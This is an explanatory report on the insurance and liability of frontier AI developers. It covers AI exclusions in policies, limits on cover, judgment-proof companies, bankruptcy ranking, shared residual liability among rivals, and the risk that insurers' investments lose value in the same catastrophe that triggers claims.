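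The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including directors and officers (D&O) cover, which protects executives sued over their decisions. The exclusion's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), so it covers far more than chatbots. The exclusion also applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS points out that a mere allegation that AI was involved could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

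| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
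| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use of AI |

For most businesses, these clauses would remove a small and uncertain part of their cover. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose a claim over that job. A frontier developer would lose far more, because generative AI is nearly all it sells. With CG 40 47 attached, its general liability policy would cover little beyond accidents such as a visitor slipping in the lobby.

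### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

American insurers in the "admitted" market, where states regulate policy wording, generally have to file a new exclusion with each state before using it. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites the news site The Information as saying that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April.

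Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched the filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions. Of these, 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states presumably accounts for 40 records, so the number of insurers is far smaller. "In force" means that an insurer may use the wording in that state, but it still has to attach the exclusion to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. The filings don't show how often insurers do so.

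*The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that AIG asked for permission to exclude AI but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion. An AIG spokesman later said that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write those forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

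Some customers do have AI exclusions. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's alleged use of generative AI. But in November 2026, the law firm Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout of AI exclusions as limited and said policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that never mention AI.

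RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) compared insurers' admitted-market filings with the harms AI had already caused. It also examined AI incidents, American lawsuits and state laws, and looked at whether insurers were excluding AI, changing their terms, covering it explicitly or saying nothing. It found a fragmented market that hadn't kept pace with businesses' adoption of AI, and identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance.

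Misinformation dominated the incidents RAND examined, but the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. An insurer that learns from lawsuits will therefore learn much more about copyright than about the errors AI systems make most often. Intellectual property was less dominant in a count by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, in which patent and copyright claims made up about 23 per cent of AI cases. Neither RAND's findings nor Gallagher's count would help an insurer much in pricing a catastrophe.

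Because RAND studied filings, its report is also limited in what it can show about frontier developers. Companies with large or unusual risks often buy from non-admitted insurers, such as those at Lloyd's, which generally don't have to file their policy wording. So the filings are a better guide to the cover available to a restaurant or a builder than to OpenAI.

### Policies written for AI

Explicit AI cover is available, mostly in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors, the top of the $25 million to $50 million range that CSIS gives for specialist policies. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small and medium businesses in March 2026. HSB gives the example of a chatbot that writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance, leading to water damage. In June the London insurer CFC added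 explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. The Australian insurer QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act if the customer can show it complied with the Act's governance rules.

These products don't fully replace what the exclusions remove. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy in the admitted market that would restore the cover contractors lose. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

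The wording of AI policies can also leave gaps. Hunton describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, which wouldn't suit a developer that releases new models every few months. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing for a stock-market listing that developers can't fully control what a model does, so an insurer could use a black-box exclusion to contest almost any serious claim against a frontier developer.

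### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The most specific public figure for a frontier developer's cover dates from October 2025 and is unconfirmed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of "up to $300 million" for emerging AI risks through Aon, but its sources disagreed about the amount, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). If $300 million is right, OpenAI's cover equaled six Munich Re policies at the full limit. It would pay for 100 deaths at the $3 million per death assumed earlier for the pandemic example.

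Anthropic's cover is harder to estimate. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance did not pay the full amount. CSIS describes the settlement as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Semafor reports that only some of the money would come from there. All three accounts are consistent with insurers having paid a small share, but none establishes how much.

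Both developers have considered paying claims with money raised from investors, according to the Financial Times. They have also reportedly looked at captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself. A developer that puts $1 billion into a captive has set the money aside for claims, but it still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. Captives therefore add no capacity to the insurance market.

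Developers have also promised to pay some of their customers' losses. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property claims against customers, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to cover. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. If these are the intellectual property indemnities, Anthropic could owe more than its insurers will pay.

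### Billions in demand

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning is consistent with the capital figures but isn't independent evidence for them. Companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and investors who lose money can sue over risks the company left out.

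George Lewin-Smith runs Testudo, which sells AI insurance and is affiliated with Lloyd's. He told the Wall Street Journal in October that the biggest AI companies were willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who heads the insurance arm of the broker Marsh, said that capacity was too small for every kind of risk created by the AI boom, but that this was changing.

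Nobody quoted in the story gave a price, which makes the demand hard to judge. On the terms used earlier for the shared-model policies (a 1 per cent yearly chance of a total loss and a 10 per cent return for investors), $5 billion of cover would cost $500 million a year, against an expected loss of $50 million. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and could pay a $5 billion claim itself. It might still buy insurance to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider had examined the risk. But a company willing to buy billions of dollars of cover at some price may not be willing to pay ten times the expected loss.

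The same month, Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. This is a serious threat from the world's largest insurance broker, but Marsh would be expected to oppose exclusions because it represents buyers and earns money when they find cover. Studer also conceded that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new risks, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to work on together. Marsh's advice can help a retailer that uses a chatbot, since the retailer has many insurers to choose from, but it does little for a frontier developer looking for $5 billion of cover, which no insurer sells.

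### Unbounded risk or missing data?

Insurers may be keeping limits low because they lack data, as they did when cyber insurance was new. According to CSIS, the cyber market took roughly 20 years to develop, with insurers writing narrow exclusions in the late 1990s and building a separate market in the 2010s. AIG's request for an exclusion it had no plans to use looks like similar caution, as does the growth of small specialist policies. Lam argues that exclusions help keep insurers in the market, since an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether.

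Insurers may see a risk in AI that more data won't make acceptable. Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

The history of cyber insurance fits both explanations. Insurers learned to price data breaches and ransomware, yet after two decades they still exclude state-backed attacks that could disable a country. AI insurance could develop the same way, with higher limits for chatbot errors and copyright claims but little cover for catastrophes. Even Trout and colleagues, who are more hopeful about the size of the market, expect societal-scale risks to need other arrangements.

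Developers find so little cover partly because there are only a handful of frontier developers, too few for an insurer to pool their risks. Another reason is silent cover, meaning AI losses that ordinary policies may cover without mentioning AI. A failure serious enough to use up a developer's policy would probably also lead businesses that used its model to claim on ordinary policies from the same insurer. An insurer that doesn't know how much it might owe on those policies has a good reason to sell the developer very little cover. The size of the worst case can't by itself explain the shortage, since a policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on each developer's policy.

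That weakens Marsh's case against exclusions, at least for frontier developers. AI exclusions could free insurers to offer developers higher limits, much as nuclear exclusions helped the reactor pools. Businesses using the developers' models would have less cover in the meantime.

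## A frontier developer that owes more than it owns

Once a catastrophe had used up a developer's insurance, victims would have to collect the rest of their damages from the developer. If it owed more than it owned, some of those damages would go unpaid. The risk of a catastrophe might also be higher, because a company that can't fully pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

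### Shavell's model of care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company owns assets worth y and might cause an accident that does harm h. It spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. The cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. But the company can't pay out more than it owns, so it chooses x to minimise

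x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two. If y is at least as large as h, the company's costs match society's and it takes the right amount of care. If y is smaller, the company ignores all the harm above y.

Suppose a $5 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would reduce society's expected losses by 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it is worth buying. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $1 billion and leave it $4 billion worse off. It would need assets of $500 billion to break even.

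That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took proper care would owe nothing, so spending the $5 billion would remove its entire 2 per cent chance of having to pay, and it would break even with $250 billion in assets. Shavell also found that negligence works better on injurers with limited assets. But a court would have to decide afterwards which precautions the developer should have taken, which would be hard when developers themselves disagree about them.

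Trout reviews a complication from the economist T. Randolph Beard. Care costs a judgment-proof company less than it appears to, because victims might otherwise have taken the money spent on it. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the example, victims had a 1 per cent chance of taking the $5 billion anyway, so spending it on care effectively costs the developer $50 million less.

The best evidence for the model comes from polluting industries. Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape the cost of environmental damage through bankruptcy. Small companies produced less and their environmental records improved, while most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. But wells leak often enough for their owners to estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk, whereas an AI developer may have little idea whether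 a precaution halves the risk of catastrophe or has no effect.

### Limited liability and the value of a gamble

Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts, so if it fails they lose only what their shares were worth. The shares are therefore worth the company's assets minus what it owes, or zero if it owes more than it has. A call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price, pays out the same way. Its holder gains from bigger swings in the price because they raise the possible payoff, which can't fall below zero.

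Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets and no debts could release a model early. Doing so would certainly earn an extra $3 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Society would lose $7 billion on average. The shareholders would have $103 billion in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other, an average of $101.97 billion. The release would therefore gain them almost $2 billion on average, while leaving victims with an average of about $9 billion in uncompensated damages.

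Debt makes the gamble more attractive. If the same developer owed lenders $90 billion, its shareholders would risk only $10 billion of their own for the same $3 billion, and their average gain would rise to $2.87 billion. A start-up that is running out of money has even less to lose. Trout thinks many founders fear falling behind their rivals more than a catastrophe, because falling behind is the more likely way for their company to fail.

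### Where victims rank in a bankruptcy

In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a building or a set of chips, collect from those assets first. The costs of the bankruptcy, some wages and some taxes are paid next. Accident victims then share what is left with the other unsecured creditors, including suppliers and ordinary bondholders, in proportion to what each is owed, and shareholders receive anything that remains.

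A frontier developer could owe very large sums to its other unsecured creditors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of them, or $441 billion. A week later, an amended filing put its total spending commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

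Suppose Anthropic failed with $200 billion in cash, owing victims $1 trillion and suppliers $441 billion. Each creditor would get about 14 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $139 billion and the suppliers $61 billion. The suppliers would probably claim less, since they could rent the computers to somebody else, unless the catastrophe had also reduced demand for AI.

Victims might also become the company's main owners, as the Johns-Manville trust did when it took 80 per cent of the shares. But Manville had other products to sell once it gave up asbestos. A frontier developer has little besides its models, so the victims' compensation would depend on sales of the technology that had injured them.

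### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

In 2025, Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, his estimate of the most that insurers would cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were extremely likely to be able to pay, since each had assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. He thought insolvency was very plausible for most start-ups, including Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, although he thought Anthropic might be able to raise more money. OpenAI might stay solvent or fail, depending on whether its investors put in more money or rushed to sell.

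Anthropic's financial position has changed completely since then. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). thezvi reports the same figure, but Tully gives $122 billion. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale was due to bring it about $79.4 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

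Together that makes about $211 billion, before any spending since June. Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million.

OpenAI has not published a listing document, and its current cash balance isn't public. It told investors that it lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion, according to Emirates 24|7's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion*. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, based on leaked documents containing audited figures.

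In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion, according to *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* on the Russian news site Sostav. A $20 billion judgment would use up the entire round. The company had no debt in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), so it could probably borrow or raise the money if investors stayed confident.

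Alphabet is still the safest of the three. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

| Developer | Cash and short-term investments | Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Value to investors | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | More than Anthropic's at end of June | Not compared here | Low trillions (2025) | Yes |
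| Anthropic | About $211bn, counting listing proceeds (interim figures, normally unaudited) | Loss of $567m (interim, normally unaudited) | About $2tn on first day of trading | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not public | Loss of $10.9bn (unaudited) | $1.25tn | Probably |

But $20 billion is small compared with the losses from the catastrophes in the earlier sections. In the pandemic example, liability for one death in ten came to $300 billion. That is more than Anthropic's cash, so the company would have to sell new shares to pay.

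Anthropic's ability to pay $1 trillion in damages would depend on how investors valued it after the disaster. On its first day of trading, the stock market valued the company at around $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Excluding cash, the business was worth about $1.8 trillion. If the disaster destroyed more than 56 per cent of that, Anthropic could not cover the damages even by giving victims everything it had. The shares had risen by more than a third that day, so a fall that large after a catastrophe is easy to imagine. Even without lawsuits, a long loss of customers could bankrupt Anthropic, because it owes more than twice its cash under contracts it can't cancel.

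The company's price before the disaster matters more for deterrence, because that is what its owners stand to lose. With $2 trillion at stake, the precaution in Shavell's example would save Anthropic's owners the full $10 billion, so they ought to buy it. A company can therefore have too little to compensate its victims and still have enough to lose that it takes care. This supports Trout's conclusion, which surprised him, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion. He thinks the race for market share matters more.

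The problem returns for the very largest losses. If the harm were the $13 trillion economic loss from the pandemic example, and courts made the developer liable for all of it, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save society $130 billion but save Anthropic's owners at most $20 billion. The owners would still spend $5 billion to cut the risk that much, but they wouldn't spend $30 billion, even though society would gain far more than that.

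### Reputation, founders, parents and executives

Developers also care about their reputations, and a company that causes a disaster will lose customers even if no court orders it to pay. But the share price already includes the profits that investors expect from those customers, so reputation can't add to what the owners lose once the shares are worthless. Concern for reputation also deters harm best when the people harmed are customers. Trout notes that competition gives companies good reason to fix faults that hurt buyers, and much less reason to prevent rare disasters that hurt strangers.

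On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." According to thezvi, the prospectus is less firm, and Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Founders have more to lose than most shareholders. An investor with 1 per cent of her savings in Anthropic can absorb the loss, but its seven co-founders control the company and have much of their wealth in it. They sold 23.65 million shares in the listing (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*), worth nearly $2 billion at the offer price, but victims of a later disaster would struggle to recover damages from that money.

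Trout doubts that money explains much of what founders do. His intuition is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If founders believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will decide humanity's future, a larger stake won't make them much more careful, but neither will a larger liability.

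Limited liability protects corporate shareholders too, so victims can't count on a rich parent company to pay. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but owning shares would not in itself make them liable to its victims. Trout counts Musk's fortune as a reason to think xAI could pay, but that money would reach victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

A parent company might put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in American industries where workers faced slow-acting hazards, which is consistent with large companies getting rid of risky work. Courts can make a parent pay, but usually only if it has abused the subsidiary's separate status. Claimants can reach Alphabet's wealth more easily as long as Google itself builds and sells the models.

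Victims could also sue executives who personally took part in the wrongdoing. This would add little compensation, since even a $10 billion fortune would cover only 1 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. But it might deter wrongdoing considerably, because an executive who could lose everything has a strong reason to be careful. Prison sentences also deter people, whatever they own. Companies weaken the threat of lawsuits by insuring their executives and promising to cover their losses. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages to the company for careless decisions. Without such protection, cautious people might refuse the job and leave it to those who worry less about disaster.

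### Making rivals pay the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law that would require all the other frontier developers to cover whatever the responsible developer could not pay. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. The proposal also resembles the charge that reactor operators pay after a nuclear accident, except that riskier developers would pay more.

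Suppose the developer with $100 billion that won't spend $5 billion to cut the risk of a $1 trillion harm has four rivals. If they had to equally split the $900 billion it couldn't pay, each would owe $225 billion. The precaution would then save each rival 1 per cent of that, or $2.25 billion, and all four together $9 billion. They would have good reason to insist on the precaution, and would save money even if they bought it for the developer.

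This is why Friedman expects developers to monitor one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, and he suggests exempting such agreements from competition law. They might also share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At present a developer earns little from inventing such a tool, because rivals can copy it, but under his scheme the inventor would gain whenever a rival used it.

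The arithmetic depends on whether the rivals can pay. If each of them also had only $100 billion, the precaution would save the five developers $1 billion each, only just matching its $5 billion cost. If the catastrophe happened anyway, it would bankrupt all five and leave victims with half of what they were owed. Richer developers could pay more, though the disaster would probably hurt their businesses too.

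Monitoring is also difficult. A developer would have to show competitors how its unreleased models work, which may be its most valuable secret, and those competitors would have an interest in calling the models unsafe. Each competitor would also prefer to leave the inspecting to the others, since they all benefit from it.

A more basic weakness of the formula for dividing the bill is that it estimates a developer's riskiness from its size. Friedman would use computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and revenue from AI. Friedman's shorter version of the proposal, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing power and revenue. A company that spent $5 billion on precautions would owe as much as an equally large one that spent nothing, unless the formula also accounted for safety work, which regulators would have to learn to judge.

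Friedman's main answer to the moral hazard of having rivals pay for part of the damage is to make them pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own money. He adds that judgment-proof developers already pass these losses on to the public. Under his scheme the losses would fall on rivals, who are better placed than the public to object and would watch a developer more closely the more reckless it seemed.

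He isn't sure that the responsible developer should have to go bankrupt before its rivals start paying. Its bankruptcy might interrupt important safety research, or let less scrupulous companies hire its staff and buy its models. The rivals could instead pay earlier and treat the money as a loan to the developer. That would keep it running, much as the Japanese government's money kept TEPCO running after Fukushima, but the rivals would then need the developer to keep selling AI so that it could repay them.

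Friedman also concedes that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. If a developer successfully blamed the attacker for a pandemic, neither it nor its rivals would owe anything.

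## An AI catastrophe that also destroys insurers' investments

Insurers invest their premiums and capital in bonds, shares and loans until claims fall due. An AI catastrophe could reduce the value of those investments just as victims made their claims, so a developer's insurer might pay much less than the policy's limit. This is called wrong-way risk, the risk that the event that makes a payment due also leaves whoever owes it unable to pay.

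### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary. A swap works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the debt defaults. By 2007 AIG had sold swaps on more than $500 billion of assets. The most dangerous swaps covered $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by pools of debts, many of them American mortgages.

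CDOs lost value as house prices fell. Insurance Journal (2011) explains that AIG then had to give its customers more collateral, so it needed cash well before most of the insured debts defaulted. In late October 2007, Goldman Sachs asked for another $3 billion in collateral and AIG agreed to $1.5 billion, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*. About two weeks later, AIG told investors it was "highly unlikely" to lose money on the swaps.

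AIG had also put its insurance subsidiaries' money into mortgages. It lent out their securities for cash, which it had to repay when the borrowers returned the securities, and used the cash to buy mortgage bonds. *AIG in Hindsight* (2015) attributes AIG's near-bankruptcy to the swaps and the securities lending together. By 16 September 2008, losses from the two activities were around $50 billion.

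The Federal Reserve and the Treasury authorised $182.3 billion of aid to AIG, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). A company created by the New York Fed took over more than $62 billion of CDOs from AIG's customers, who cancelled their swaps in return. Luhby (2010), in *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*, reports that a congressional panel complained that the rescue paid all of AIG's creditors and business partners in full. Without the rescue, banks that had bought protection from AIG against a mortgage crash would have lost much of it when the crash came.

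The government eventually recovered more than it had paid in, helped by a recovery in the markets.

### The share an insurer can still pay

The value of a policy, leaving aside what a cautious buyer would pay for peace of mind, is its average payout:

p × L × s

where p is the chance of the event in a year, L is the sum insured, and s is the share of that sum the insurer can pay given that the event has happened.

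Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $10 billion policy against a catastrophe that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The insurer has no other customers and holds $10 billion of assets. If the assets would keep their value in the catastrophe, s is 100 per cent and the cover is worth $100 million a year. If the insurer holds technology shares and data-centre loans, and the catastrophe wipes out 60 per cent of their value, s is 40 per cent and the cover is worth $40 million a year.

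In 99 years out of 100, the insurer has $10 billion and no claims, so its accounts show no problem. Its credit rating might not show one either, because a rating measures how likely a company is to default in general, while s depends on what happens in one rare kind of year.

The lower s also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. The insurer expects to pay out only $40 million a year, so competition could push the premium well below the $100 million of expected harm. Halving the risk might then save the developer $20 million a year instead of $50 million. The insurer is judgment-proof in this case, like the developer in Shavell's model, and a developer that is also judgment-proof might even prefer the cheaper policy.

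### What insurers own

American insurers had $9.6 trillion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. A year earlier, bonds made up 60 per cent of the total, and 95.1 per cent of those bonds were in the association's two highest credit classes.

Insurers' exposure to AI is harder to measure because much of it is in private credit, which means loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders. The International Monetary Fund, citing Moody's, puts private lending at about 35 per cent of American life insurers' balance sheets, according to Cyprus Mail's *Investors pull funds from private credit as tech markets wobble* (2026). Woleben and Zawacki found that private placements made up 23.4 per cent of the bonds held by all American insurers in 2025, up from 18.3 per cent in 2021, though they note that this category includes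 simple bonds that institutions trade freely. Neither figure measures how much of the money went to AI.

Data-centre debt is growing, however. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in March 2026 that technology companies' off-balance-sheet borrowing was increasing insurers' exposure to those companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The NAIC is reviewing the credit ratings of insurers' data-centre investments, some of which received high ratings before the buildings were finished. The ratings matter because an insurer with lower-rated investments must hold more capital, as Lucas (2026) explains in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. Since January the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches.

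Supervisors disagree about how worrying private credit is, or at least stress different things. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2025) called insurers' overall exposure moderate but noted that it was growing rapidly. In May 2026 the European Central Bank tested a shock in which private loans lost value, followed by loans to software companies and then markets more broadly. Asia Insurance Post reports that insurers had the largest absolute losses in the test, partly because other lenders had first claim on the borrowers' money. Barclays analysts thought investors' fears about American life insurers were overdone.

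Most of this evidence concerns life insurers, while a developer's liability cover comes mainly from property and casualty insurers. Life insurers would matter more after a pandemic, because they would owe death claims. But reinsurers back both kinds of insurer and rely heavily on investment income. The consulting firm BCG found that property and casualty reinsurers earned an average 16 per cent return on tangible equity from 2021 to 2025, of which about 9 percentage points came from investments.

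That weakens the earlier estimate that reinsurers could pay their $60 billion share of a $300 billion catastrophe from one year's profits and catastrophe budget. If investments supplied the same proportion of reinsurers' expected $51 billion profit, a year with no investment return would leave about $22 billion. The $21.5 billion catastrophe budget would bring that to about $44 billion, and the remaining $16 billion or so would have to come from capital. Reinsurers could afford that, but investment losses would reduce their capital further.

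### Chips leased to Anthropic

In October 2026 the investment firm Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion financing for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) describes who loses if Anthropic stops paying. The senior lenders collect first, and investors in roughly $18 billion of junior debt get what remains. If selling the equipment raises less than 72.5 per cent of the rent still owed, Broadcom, which made it, must pay the senior lenders the difference.

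If $100 of rent is outstanding and the equipment sells for $60, Broadcom owes $12.50. If Anthropic instead fails because of an AI catastrophe, and its rivals are cutting back too, the equipment might sell for only $20. Broadcom would then owe $52.50, more than four times as much, just as its own chip sales were falling. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion in total. The guarantee could therefore be much less reliable for a senior lender after a catastrophe than after an ordinary default.

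Observer doesn't name any insurers that have bought this debt. But Gray told analysts that some of Blackstone's insurance clients were considering selling a technology company's bonds to buy debt backed by equipment leased to the same company. The switch might protect them if only that company failed, but it would help less if demand for AI equipment collapsed everywhere.

### Policies on data centres and their debts

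Insurers also cover the data centres themselves. Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test* reports that one insurance facility run by the broker Marsh covers construction for up to $2.7 billion. Blum and Lederer, in *The big deal about data centers*, note that one campus can cost billions to replace and that data centres increasingly cluster in a few places. An insurer might cover buildings in one cluster and own debt that depends on their rent. An attack on the cluster would then produce claims and reduce the money available to pay them.

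Some insurers protect lenders against default. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reports that Barclays has been asking insurers whether they would cover more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. This is the closest current parallel to AIG's swaps, because a slump in AI could both trigger claims and damage the insurers' investments.

The situation is still very different from AIG's. The talks are exploratory, and the amount is small compared with $78 billion. Credit insurance also usually pays after a borrower defaults, so a fall in the debt's market price alone wouldn't create a demand for cash. Several credit insurers told the broker Willis that they had reached or were approaching their limits for data centres, which suggests they are watching how much they could lose.

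Insurers could also need cash to repay short-term loans. American insurers had more than $400 billion of short-term borrowing in 2024, an inflation-adjusted increase of 82 per cent in a decade, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *The Credit Hazard Lurking in Your Retirement Funds*. If lenders refused to renew those loans during a crisis, insurers might have to sell bonds and shares at low prices, which would reduce the value of other insurers' holdings.

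### A fall in AI shares without an accident

AI shares can fall because profits disappoint, without anyone being hurt. Investors' worries about AI companies helped push major share indices down by about 4 to 6 per cent over three months in late 2026, with little effect so far on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Even a much larger fall of this kind would not by itself require liability insurers to pay victims. The insurers would have less capital for a later accident, but they would have time to raise more or sell less cover. However, a slump could directly cause claims against insurers of data-centre loans, so they face wrong-way risk even without an accident.

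The problem for liability insurers is a catastrophe that itself causes AI companies' share prices to fall, because governments restrict AI and customers abandon it. Trout and colleagues report that the main AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Investors therefore have much more to lose if opinion turns against AI than they did a few years ago.

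But a catastrophe might not cause a lasting crash. If investors blamed one developer's carelessness, its rivals might gain customers. American shares lost about a third of their value at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic but recovered within six months. Lawsuits against an AI developer would take much longer than that, so an insurer's investments could recover before it had to pay. The insurer would still have to survive until then, because regulators can take control of an insurer whose assets no longer cover its liabilities.

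### Safer assets

Ordinary insurers hold a lot of high-grade bonds, which is a good reason to doubt that one would pay as little as 40 per cent. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion in assets, owes $80 billion on other policies and has sold $20 billion of AI cover. Its assets are $60 billion in bonds, $15 billion in shares, and $25 billion in private loans and other assets. If a catastrophe cuts the value of these holdings by 5, 40 and 16 per cent respectively (all guesses), the insurer loses $13 billion and has $87 billion left for $100 billion of claims. If all policyholders rank equally, s is 87 per cent.

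The insurer is insolvent, but the AI victims get most of their money. The other policyholders lose 13 per cent of theirs, so people who insured their houses help to pay for the AI catastrophe. The insurer would have to lose $60 billion to bring s down to 40 per cent, and a loss that large is plausible only for a specialised insurer or a developer's captive that had invested very badly.

Government bonds might even gain value as investors look for safety. Highly rated corporate bonds offer less protection, because some of the safest borrowers are the companies building AI data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest of these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or around 8 per cent of all bonds from highly rated companies.

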